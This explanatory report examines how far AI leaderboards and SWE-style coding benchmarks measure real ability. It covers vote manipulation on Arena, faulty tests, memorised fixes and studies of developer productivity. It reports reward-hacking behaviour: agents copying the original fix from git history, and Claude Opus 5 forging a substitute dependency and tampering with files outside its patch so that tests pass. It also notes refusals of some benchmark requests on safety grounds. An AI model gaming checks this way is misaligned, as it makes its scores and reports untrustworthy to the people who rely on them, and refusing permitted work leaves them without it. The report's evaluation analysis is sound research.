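Huang and colleagues ran the same check on other arenas, on an expert-marked test called MT-bench and on basketball results:

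| Data | Results removed to change first place | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena (images) | 28 | 29,845 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (websites) | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert raters | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

The Chatbot Arena result is less serious than it sounds. The two models were successive versions of GPT-4 with almost the same rating, so they were effectively tied before the researchers removed any votes. The researchers also chose the two most damaging votes out of more than 57,000, and removing two at random would almost never change the order. Basketball rankings also look fragile by this measure, even though the winner of each game is certain.

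MT-bench's rankings were much more stable. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and 80 carefully written questions may explain this, and *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also credits the experts. But MT-bench compared only six models, and the gap between first and second place was probably wider. Replacing human voters with AI judges made no consistent difference. On Chatbot Arena, removing nine of the 49,938 AI verdicts still changed which model ranked first.

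Deliberate manipulation is a more practical worry. Huang and colleagues cite a study in which a few hundred planted votes, out of 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of the Arena ranking. An attacker must identify which unnamed model wrote each answer, which another team showed is possible. LMArena's policy lists several defences, including bot detection, a daily limit on votes from each internet address, and a delay before leaderboard updates so that staff can deal with problems. These defences make an attack harder, but they don't address voters who choose at random. In one simulation, replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by as many as five places.

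### Votes on finished work

Arena now has separate leaderboards for agents, websites, documents, search, images and video. In November 2025 it launched Code Arena, where two hidden models each build a working website from the same prompt and the visitor tries both before voting. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) released 6,858 of these comparisons, after dropping ties, sites that failed to build, and votes from people who had used the websites for less than one minute or more than ten. Using a website is a better check than reading an answer, because a visitor who clicks through a shop's checkout can discover that a button doesn't work. But ten minutes is too short to learn whether the code is secure or easy to change later.

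*DSArena* (2026) extends ranking by human votes to data science. Each agent prepares the data, builds a statistical model and writes a report as a PDF or slides, and people vote without knowing which agent wrote each report. DSArena also records voters' reasons and measurable features of the reports and the analysis process, so researchers can examine whether people vote based on the quality of the analysis or the report's appearance. Similar projects collect votes on code suggestions inside programmers' editors (Copilot Arena) and on answers to scientific questions (SciArena). Voters in these two projects are more like the people who would use the product, so a buyer in the same field can learn more from their votes than from a general ranking.

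In October 2026 Arena added an alignment ranking. It measures whether models do things the user did not ask for, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report finishing a task, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Several OpenAI models ranked near the top of the first, preliminary table, and Claude Opus 5.5 ranked sixth. Later that month Opus 5.5 led the new version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, so a buyer choosing an agent to work unsupervised could draw up a different shortlist from each ranking.

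## Do SWE-style coding tests measure the ability to fix software?

SWE-style tests mostly measure whether a model can make a well-described change to a public open-source project. Models have become very good at this, but the scores don't reliably show how good they are. Some tests reject correct fixes, others accept incomplete ones, and models have remembered or copied some of the answers. These faults affect both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as a replacement for Verified.

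### How SWE-bench works

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task comes from a real issue on GitHub (a bug report or a request for a change) and the pull request that resolved it. A test runs as follows:

1. The model receives the text of the issue and a copy of the project as it stood before the fix.
2. It explores and edits the code without seeing the tests that will grade its work.
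3. The grader runs "fail-to-pass" tests, which fail on the old code and pass once the original developers' fix is in place.
4. The grader also runs "pass-to-pass" tests, which passed before the fix and should still pass, to check that the model has not broken anything else.

A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes. Passing them doesn't establish that the project's maintainers would accept the change.

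The method works well when the tests check what the issue describes. In one task, a function in the mathematics library sympy crashes on the expression (2*x)/(x-1), and the test runs the function on that expression and checks the answer. But developers write tests to confirm their own fix, and those tests may reject other valid fixes. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from the machine-learning library scikit-learn. The issue reports that a function ignores one of its settings. To pass, a model must add a warning with the exact wording that the developers chose in a discussion it can't see.

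To remove such tasks, OpenAI hired 93 Python developers to review 1,699 of the originals. Three developers rated each task for the clarity of the issue and the fairness of the tests, and one serious objection was enough to reject it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks. To make up the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI kept as many of the longest remaining tasks as it could and chose the rest at random. GPT-4o's best score on SWE-bench Verified was 33.2%, compared with 16% on the original benchmark.

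The 500 tasks cover a narrow part of a programmer's work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), a review for Epoch AI, reports that 87% are bug fixes and nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. OpenAI's reviewers thought an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks in under an hour. The selection also favours clearly written issues with one obvious solution, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can handle vague requests or design new features.

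### Tests that reject correct fixes

By early 2026, progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed. The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were the cause. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and another team checked every problem they raised. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%) had serious faults.

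In 49 of the 82, the tests were too narrow because they required one particular way of writing the fix. For example, one pylint task is to make a diagram-drawing tool show the type hints in a program. The tests import a helper function by the name the original developers gave it, `get_annotation`, which does not appear in the issue. A fix that produces the right diagram but gives the helper another name will fail.

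In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for things the issue did not request. For example, one sympy pull request fixed three bugs in a function, but the SWE-bench task describes only one of them. Models often fixed that bug but failed the tests for the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, well above the 5–10% that Brand and Denain estimated in June 2025. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems could solve and judged 14 of the 40 invalid. Applying that 35% rate to all 85 tasks gives about 6% of the benchmark, and including tasks that only one or two systems solved raises the estimate to 10%. OpenAI's figure is higher because its engineers found faults in a larger share of the tasks they read, 82 of 138. A 35% rate on those 138 tasks would give only about 10% of the benchmark, so the choice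 of hard tasks doesn't explain the difference.

OpenAI's figure may still be too low for the whole benchmark, because nobody reviewed the other 362 tasks. The audit was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too lax, since it only covered tasks that o3 often failed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) cites a study, SWE-ABS, that added stricter tests to SWE-bench Verified. Among the top 30 submissions, about 20% of the patches (code changes) that had passed then failed, and all 30 changed rank.

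Aggarwal and Hu checked all 500 tasks for tests that could reject correct fixes. They gave two AI models the issue and the tests for each task, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. The models agreed that the tests were too strict in 23% of the tasks. The top 30 submissions solved 31% of these tasks on average, compared with 88% of the rest.

A low success rate could simply mean the tasks were hard, so the researchers also had a model loosen the suspect requirements and regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of these would have passed any weaker test. When the researchers forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Counting every newly passing patch as correct would add between 33 and 60 tasks to each submission's total and change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains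 as an upper limit, because a patch can pass the loosened test and still be wrong.

Lax tests raise scores and strict tests lower them, but the errors don't reliably cancel out. Lax tests favor models whose patches look right but miss unusual cases, while strict tests penalize models that write sound but unconventional code. The faults can therefore change models' rankings as well as their scores.

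### Memorised fixes

The issues, the fixes and the later versions of the code are all public, so models may have seen them during training. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. One of them, from Django, requires a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning referred to Django adding a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

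Memory therefore helps a model pass narrow tests, because a model that remembers the fix already knows the name it would otherwise have to guess. Knowledge of Django's history is useful to someone who works on Django, but it won't help a company with private code.

OpenAI then tested models from three developers. It gave GPT-5 the details of each task, including the fix, and allowed it 15 turns to draw the same details out of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A separate AI judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away in the strongest cases. All three models had memorised at least some tasks:

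- GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix exactly after seeing a short piece of the issue.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word from the code that one fix had changed.
- Gemini 3 Flash produced both the description of a task and its fix from the task's identification number.

OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorised, so these examples do not show how many points memory adds to a score. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a study in which models correctly named the paths of relevant files up to 76% of the time for SWE-bench and up to 53% of the time for files outside it. The second figure shows how much a model can get right without having seen the benchmark, since an issue often gives clues about where the fault is.

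*BenchChecker* (2026) removed the tasks it identified as contaminated and recalculated the scores of the top ten submissions. The largest relative drop was 11.8%, which would lower a score of 75% to about 66%. On tasks that should take an engineer one to four hours, every submission's score dropped by more than 20%. *BenchChecker* interprets this as a sign that models rely more on memory when a bug is hard. That is plausible, but the group has only about 42 tasks, and widely discussed bugs may also be easier to solve for other reasons.

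One study found that for about a third of successful patches, the issue or its comments already contained the solution. Brand and Denain do not consider this a flaw, because people who report real bugs often suggest a fix. But a buyer whose bug reports do not include hints can still expect a lower success rate.

### SWE-Bench Pro and the second audit

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, had released it the previous September. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 projects in several programming languages. The original fixes are larger than those in SWE-bench Verified, averaging 107 changed lines across four files.

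The designers tried to prevent both of the older benchmark's problems. They had people list the requirements for each task and, where necessary, the names that the tests used. This should have dealt with cases like `get_annotation`. To discourage developers from training on the answers, they chose public projects with copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. They also bought private code from startups. The public set has 731 tasks, and Scale AI keeps the other 1,134 private.

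Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* reports lower scores on the private startup code than on the public set. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%, and GPT-5 from 23.1% to 14.9%. Scale presents this as evidence that private code measures ability more realistically. But the startup tasks may also be harder, so the drop does not show how much the models had memorised from the public projects.

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published an audit of the 731 tasks in the public set. An automated filter examined the tasks, the models' attempts and the reasons for failure, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents with access to the code then investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In a separate review, engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarised the results as about 30% broken and withdrew its recommendation.

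Despite the added requirements, many tests still checked for things the instructions did not mention, and some contradicted the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specify one space but whose hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

OpenAI also reported that the best score on the public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Part of this rise comes from changes in test conditions. GPT-5 scored 23.3% when Scale limited it to 50 turns, and Scale's leaderboard now lists it at 41.8% with a limit of 250. The 80.3% came from Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own harness, according to the score-tracking site Wombatech. Measured from 41.8%, the top score roughly doubled instead of more than tripling, and even that comparison mixes two harnesses.

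### How a score can exceed 70%

If 30% of the tasks rejected every valid answer, a model that solved all the others honestly would score 70%. But 80.3% of 731 tasks is 587, so the best model must have passed some of the tasks that OpenAI called broken. The minimum number follows from assuming that it solved every sound task:

| | Agent-assisted review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
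| Sound tasks | 531 | 482 |
| Broken tasks passed, at least | 56 | 105 |
| Tasks with lax tests as a main fault | about 30 | about 69 |

Lax tests explain some of these passes. OpenAI counts a task as broken if its tests accept incomplete work, and a model can easily pass such a task. But even if the model passed every task in the last row, lax tests would not explain at least 26 passes under the first review and 36 under the second. These figures are approximate because engineers often found several faults in one task.

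Lucky guesses probably account for some of the rest. A strict test accepts only one of several valid answers, but a model may happen to choose that one. Models are quite good at making the same choices as the original developers. Aggarwal and Hu's judges flagged four tasks in SWE-bench Verified as too strict, even though nearly all the top systems solved them. The tests required details such as a particular order for a list or the shape of an array.

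A model could also pass by remembering the fix or finding a copy of it during the test. OpenAI's earlier contamination check in February found less memorisation in SWE-Bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. This makes memory a less likely explanation for most passes, but a model may need to remember only one name to pass a strict test.

The audit cannot show how many passes came from each of these causes, because its reviewers labelled tasks, not successful attempts. A record of the model's actions would show whether it copied a fix. But a guessed name and a remembered one produce the same code, and the model's written reasoning may not explain where the name came from. Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking older and newer models to supply the hidden details, first from the issue alone and then with the project's code. If only models trained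 after the fix became public could supply a detail without the code, memory would be the likely source.

Some broken tasks make a model look worse than it is and others make it look better. The balance may differ between models, so readers can't correct a score by adding or subtracting 30%.

### Copied fixes

SWE-Bench Pro had another fault that OpenAI's audit did not count. The test environment contained the project's full git history, which records every change, including the later one that fixed the bug. A model could find the developers' fix there and submit it. With internet access, it could also download the fixed code from GitHub.

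Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* records that the company removed its version of SWE-Bench Pro in June 2026, a month after the index began. According to The Decoder, it did so because some models had copied solutions from the repository history. Artificial Analysis replaced the test with Datacurve's DeepSWE. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex then rose from 65 points to 76 and overtook Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. The new test also had different tasks, so copying may explain only part of the change.

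Copying can change how models rank because some do it far more than others. According to AI Engineer's summary of a conference talk on DeepSWE, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a fix from the history in 25% of the runs examined, Opus 4.7 in 18%, and Gemini models in about 1%. The speaker had seen no case from a GPT model. These figures count attempts to copy, whether or not they succeeded, and Datacurve benefits if people lose trust in a rival test.

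CAIS also found agents retrieving existing fixes. It hid the history, blocked GitHub and ran its own tests. Under these conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, compared with the 53.4% Anthropic had reported. The harnesses differed, but the result gives no sign that copying inflated Anthropic's figure.

A model that copies a fix may have been able to solve the problem on its own. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Scale AI and the AI developer Reflection AI, describes a leading model that copied the original solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The other 114 amount to nearly 16 percentage points on the 731-task benchmark, more than enough to change a close ranking.

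The older benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, had the same weakness. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) found models reading the original fixes in the git history. Epoch AI now deletes all later history from each task and blocks network access, which protects its scores against copying better than an open environment would. A model can still use fixes it remembers from training.

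### OpenAI's interest and Scale AI's repairs

OpenAI had a reason to want SWE-Bench Pro discredited, because it competes on the benchmarks it criticises. It published the second audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol, when a rival held the top score on SWE-Bench Pro, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. GPT-5.5 in Codex had scored only 31 on the version of the benchmark that Artificial Analysis used, but between 64 and 84 on the other tests in the index.

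Others have nevertheless found support for its main finding. Aggarwal and Hu of Purdue University judged 35% of the public tasks too strict. They checked their method partly against labels from OpenAI's 2024 review, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Datacurve reports that the SWE-Bench Pro graders wrongly failed 25% of the attempts it checked and wrongly passed 8%, but it also has an interest of its own, which is a reason for caution.

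The strongest support comes from Scale AI, which had the most to lose from admitting the faults. In October 2026 it released SWE-Bench Pro V2, for which Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Many of the repairs changed only the files used for grading, so not all 480 tasks had necessarily been giving wrong results. But in 141 tasks the main problem was a test that checked for something the instructions did not mention, and in another 15 the instructions and tests contradicted each other. These 156 tasks make up 21% of the benchmark.

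Scale's engineers rewrote the instructions and left the hidden tests almost unchanged. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor its solution, then had to solve the task using the new instructions. In one task, the model had to report the names of applications on a Mac. When a name was missing, models followed the instructions and gave "Sample.app", but the test expected "Sample". No model solved this task in the earlier runs, but all five systems that Scale compared solved it once the instructions said to remove ".app".

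The new version also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, because some agents had passed by tampering with files outside their patch. For example, when Claude Opus 5 could not download software it needed, it forged a substitute. The fake passed in the agent's own environment but failed in the fresh copy.

After these repairs, with copying blocked, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks and GPT-6 Astra solved 96.9%. Every task was solved by at least one system, so a perfect score is now possible. These results are good evidence that the best models can carry out well-specified changes in public projects, and that flaws in the benchmark caused many earlier failures. They are weaker evidence about unfamiliar code. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the fixes were public before the models' release and that their safeguards can't rule out memorisation during training.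 The benchmark also has little room left to measure improvement, since Claude Opus 5 failed only four tasks.

### What developers report now

Developers have not agreed on a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. When OpenAI stopped recommending it, the company named no alternative and asked for new benchmarks written by experienced programmers specifically for testing models. *TestJack* (October 2026), a study of coding benchmarks, still calls SWE-bench Verified the de facto standard, while Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its site.

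Some developers keep the old tests but take precautions. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, it screened SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and a multilingual version for signs of memorisation and left the suspect tasks out of its headline scores. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a scientific model, gives a SWE-Bench Pro result from an environment modified so that the model could not read fixes from the git logs. Ganhotra wants leaderboards to publish such checks as part of an audit trail.

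The Coding Agent Index has moved further from the SWE-bench design. Since October 2026 it has combined command-line tasks, questions about existing code, and FrontierCode, whose graders judge whether a maintainer would merge a change. Artificial Analysis scores a FrontierCode attempt zero if the agent looked up the original solution.

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026), another new test, has 100 change requests that working engineers wrote for it, 76 of which are held out. The typical request is 148 words long, and the reference solution changes 471 lines. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.7% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46.5%, although Fable 5.1 had been slightly ahead on SWE-Bench Pro V2, with 99.1% to Astra's 96.9%. Pigott used a different harness, awarded partial credit and chose tasks because they were difficult for current models, so the lower scores do not show that the older ones were false. But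 a buyer who took the near-perfect scores as evidence that the two models were equally good at coding would have missed a 17-point gap on these larger tasks.

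## Do higher coding scores mean code that developers accept and work that gets done faster?

Models with higher coding scores tend to write more code that developers would accept, but much less than the scores suggest. The evidence on speed is mixed. In early 2025, experienced programmers took longer with AI, although the best models could already solve about half of SWE-bench Verified. In a November 2026 pilot, a better model saved a lot of time on one difficult task. But the developers Hua followed merged about as much code after upgrading to higher-scoring models as before.

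### What maintainers would merge

The maintainers of an open-source project decide which changes go into it. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers review 296 patches that models had written for SWE-bench Verified. The patches addressed 95 issues in the scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest projects. They came from GPT-5 and four Claude models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without knowing who or what had written each patch, the maintainers decided whether they would merge it, gave their main reason if they would not, and estimated how close it was to a version they could merge.

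The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them this time, a sign of how subjective such decisions are. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. A model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%, because the maintainers accept its patches half as often as they accept the human fixes.

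The adjustment is uncertain because the 68% comes from only 47 human patches, which gives it a margin of about 13 points either way. The model in the example would score 62% if the true rate were 55%, and 42% if it were 81%. The published intervals do not include this uncertainty. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human fixes, which were already in their projects, and this would make the models look worse by comparison.

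After the adjustment, the models' merge rates averaged 24.2 percentage points below their automated grader scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. These figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the issues, while maintainers would have merged its patch on 23%, or 33% after adjustment. The adjusted gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

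Some of the rejected patches did not solve the reported problem, and others solved it but broke something else. Many worked but were badly written, for example too long or not in the project's style. A developer can often tidy a clumsy patch in a few minutes, but a patch that only appears to fix a bug may reach customers. When METR also counted patches that maintainers judged more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap narrowed from 35 points to 24, so many patches needed more than a light edit.

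Models with similar test scores could also differ in code quality. GPT-5 had 61 patches that passed the tests and Claude Opus 4 had 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of the Claude models.

### How much of the gap comes from the study's design?

Each model had one attempt and no feedback. Human developers usually get comments on a patch and revise it, and METR thinks better prompts or feedback could fix many of the models' problems. The merge rates therefore apply only to first attempts submitted unchanged, and don't measure how much a model could do with a developer's help.

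The review also differed from normal practice. The issues were old, and the maintainers could not run the automated checks they usually rely on, although they knew the patches had passed a set of tests. They also agreed to overlook it when patches lacked tests, which favoured the models because many projects expect a patch to include them.

The models in the maintainers' study are also old. Claude Opus 5 has since scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified in a run by Vals AI, far above any of them. Subtracting 24 points from that score would not give a reliable merge rate, because the gap may have changed as models improved.

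Faulty tests could also explain part of the gap. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, which overstates the gap if the tests fail good patches. When maintainers checked 31 failed patches on 27 issues, they found valid patches on only one issue, or 3.7%. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found tests that could reject correct fixes in 75 of 138 tasks, or 54%.

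The difference comes largely from how each team chose its sample. OpenAI examined tasks that its o3 model had often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for repeated failure. The 31 patches came from a pilot and a later check and were not a random sample. None came from Django, the project behind nearly half the benchmark. The reviewers also answered different questions. OpenAI's engineers considered whether a test could reject a correct fix, while the maintainers judged whether a particular failed patch was good. A bad patch can fail an unfair test, so judging the patch bad does not show that the test was fair. Finding one issue out of 27 also does not rule out a true rate as high as 19%.

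Even on OpenAI's figures, unfair tests would probably explain less than half of the gap. Suppose the models had written working fixes for all 75 tasks, which make up 15% of the benchmark, and the tests had rejected every fix. If maintainers accepted those fixes as often as they accepted patches that passed the tests, the adjusted merge rate would rise by about 9 points, leaving a gap of about 15 points.

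### Are models getting better at writing code that maintainers accept?

Scores from the automated grader rose 9.6 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. The standard error is 5.5, so the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Among only the models that led the field at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the score. METR regards these results as weak evidence that the scores exaggerate progress.

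The result also depends on whether growth is measured in points or relative to the average. The adjusted and unadjusted figures together imply that test scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted merge rates by about 18. But the merge rates were lower to begin with. Relative to their averages, test scores grew by about 49% a year and merge rates by about 55%, so by this measure the scores did not exaggerate progress.

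An online reanalysis of the merge rates claimed that models had not improved at programming for over a year. It compared a flat line with a steadily rising one by repeatedly fitting each to part of the data and using it to predict the rest. The average squared error was 0.0100 for the flat line and 0.0129 for the rising line. These correspond to typical misses of about 10 and 11 percentage points, so the flat line was only slightly better.

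Data from five models cannot support such a strong claim. Each merge rate comes from about 95 issues, and a typical model's adjusted rate has a margin of error of about 12 points either way from chance alone. With this much noise, a flat line can predict better than a rising one even if models are improving, because a slope fitted to so few points changes a lot when one is left out. The five also include both the developers' largest models and cheaper ones, and none is newer than September 2025.

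Models can also make real progress while the merge rate stays flat. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that maintainers would merge barely rose. But many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed them, and their only problem was poor code quality. A developer willing to clean up the code would have found the newer model more useful.

### What happened when developers upgraded

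Hua's study of GitHub covers newer models and work that developers chose for themselves, but it sets a lower standard for acceptance. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from any other account. Half of the merges came within about half an hour. A merge therefore shows that the developer was satisfied with the code, but not that anyone else had checked it.

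Besides the suspension of Claude Fable 5, Hua examined five upgrades in which developers moved to a newer Claude model that scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Among the 1,208 developers who switched, the share of pull requests merged within a week changed by −0.9 percentage points (interval −1.9 to +0.2). The share that failed an automated check, which does not depend on the author's opinion, also hardly changed.

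The number of merged pull requests had more room to grow than the merge rate, which was already about 95%. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. This is not clear evidence of an increase, but it does not rule out one of up to 10%, which many companies would find valuable.

Hua suggests that developers mostly give AI agents tasks that the older models could already do, and rarely the harder problems that account for the higher scores. Developers also did not seem to give the new models more ambitious work, since the length of the descriptions, the number of files mentioned and the share of new features stayed about the same. If this explanation is right, a score can accurately measure a model's ability and still poorly predict what a team will gain from it.

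The comparison covers only the week before and the week after each release, so developers had little time to find new uses for a model. They also chose whether to switch models. Only about 1% of merged pull requests made with Claude Code named the model in the description, although pull requests that named it were merged about as often as those that didn't.

### Measured time and felt time

A count of merged changes does not show how long each one took. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of AI's effect on working time. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with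 Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers described the tasks before the coin flip. This matters because AI can raise other measures of output without getting more work done, for example by writing longer code or splitting one change into several. The developers reported their own hours, and the researchers also collected screen recordings.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed they had saved 20%. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. A team could therefore confidently tell its manager that a new AI tool had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

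Benchmark scores did not predict this either. According to METR, which also ran the trial, the best models of that time could solve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified on their own. But a model that often succeeds can still waste time, because someone has to write the instructions, wait and check the result. Suppose a task takes 120 minutes by hand, and trying the model first takes 40. If the model succeeds half the time, the average is 40 + 60 = 100 minutes, which is 20 minutes faster than working by hand. If it meets the project's standards only a quarter of the time, the average is 40 + 90 = 130 minutes, which is 10 minutes slower.

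The projects' strict standards were probably not the only cause of the slowdown in the trial. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible factors and found evidence that five contributed. They warn against applying the result to other kinds of developers or to later models.

A larger experiment began in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

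| Group | Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later experiment, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later experiment, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. But the results probably understate the time saved. More developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction.

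Tasks had also become harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it difficult to say how long each task had taken. METR believes that AI was saving developers more time by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The estimate for the original developers moved from 19% slower to 18% faster, so *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, is wrong to call it "essentially unchanged". The size of the change is still uncertain, because only ten of the sixteen developers returned and the two intervals overlap slightly.

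Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they rely on the kind of self-assessment that proved inaccurate in the 2025 trial. In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, who typically estimated that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR gave reasons to doubt that the gain was so large.

The survey asked about speed and value separately. METR (2026) defines speed as the difference in how long tasks take. Suppose a developer uses an agent to build, in one hour, a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The work went 20 times faster, but if nobody would have thought the dashboard worth 20 hours of work, its value to the company is much less than that.

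Faster coding can also make more work for other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the software vendor Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted up to May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. These trends within companies were not measured in an experiment, so other changes at the companies may be partly responsible.

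A study of Microsoft's introduction of coding agents in early 2026 found a clearer gain. Developers who adopted Claude Code or GitHub Copilot's command-line agent merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the increase lasted four months, according to Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-generated article. The study compared having an agent with not having one, so it is evidence that agents can raise output but provides little evidence about the benefit of choosing the agent with the higher score.

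### A better model on the same task

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing AI model extra training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, which means they worked 1.8 times as fast.

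This design avoids two problems with the earlier experiment, because participants could not hold back tasks and nobody had to work without AI. But the result comes from a single task, and a speed-up of 1.8 times does not necessarily mean a much better script. Suppose the people with Opus 4.6 had cut the script's running time from 100 minutes to 40 after 4.4 hours, and to 37 after eight. If the people with Fable 5 had reached 37 minutes after 4.4 hours, the speed-up would be 1.8 times, but their script would be only three minutes faster than the other group's at 4.4 hours. The 3.6 hours saved would matter more to someone who needs the script quickly than to someone with a week to spare.

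Benchmark scores would have predicted which model did better, but not by how much. Anthropic reported 80.0% on SWE-Bench Pro for Fable 5 and 53.4% for Opus 4.6, so Fable 5 solved 1.5 times as many tasks and Opus 4.6 failed 2.3 times as many. The measured speed-up of 1.8 lies between these ratios, but that could easily be a coincidence, because there is no established way to convert scores into hours.

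A forecast would also depend on the choice of benchmark. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports that Fable 5 led Claude Opus 4.8 by 20 points on APEX-SWE but by 10.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. Mercor runs APEX-SWE and gives each score a margin of error of about 6 points. Hua lists smaller leads of 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 1.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.1. The Terminal-Bench lead is small largely because Fable 5 refused some requests on safety grounds, and Opus 4.8 took over in one run out of five.

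In the pilot, Fable 5 cut the time to reach the same result by 45% compared with Opus 4.6, which came out only four months earlier. That saving is also much larger than the roughly 8% that Merali found for a model one year newer. A better model may have had fewer chances to help in Merali's experiment, which used short tasks and a plain chat window.

If the pilot's speed-up applied to all of a developer's work, someone who upgraded could finish up to 80% more in a week. Hua's data rule out an average increase of much more than 10% in merged pull requests, although none of the upgrades she studied was to Fable 5. The kind of work may explain the difference. A stronger model can keep finding ways to speed up a script, because a script can nearly always run a little faster and a quick test shows whether a change has helped. A routine bug fix is finished once it works, so a stronger model makes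 little difference if the older one could already do it.

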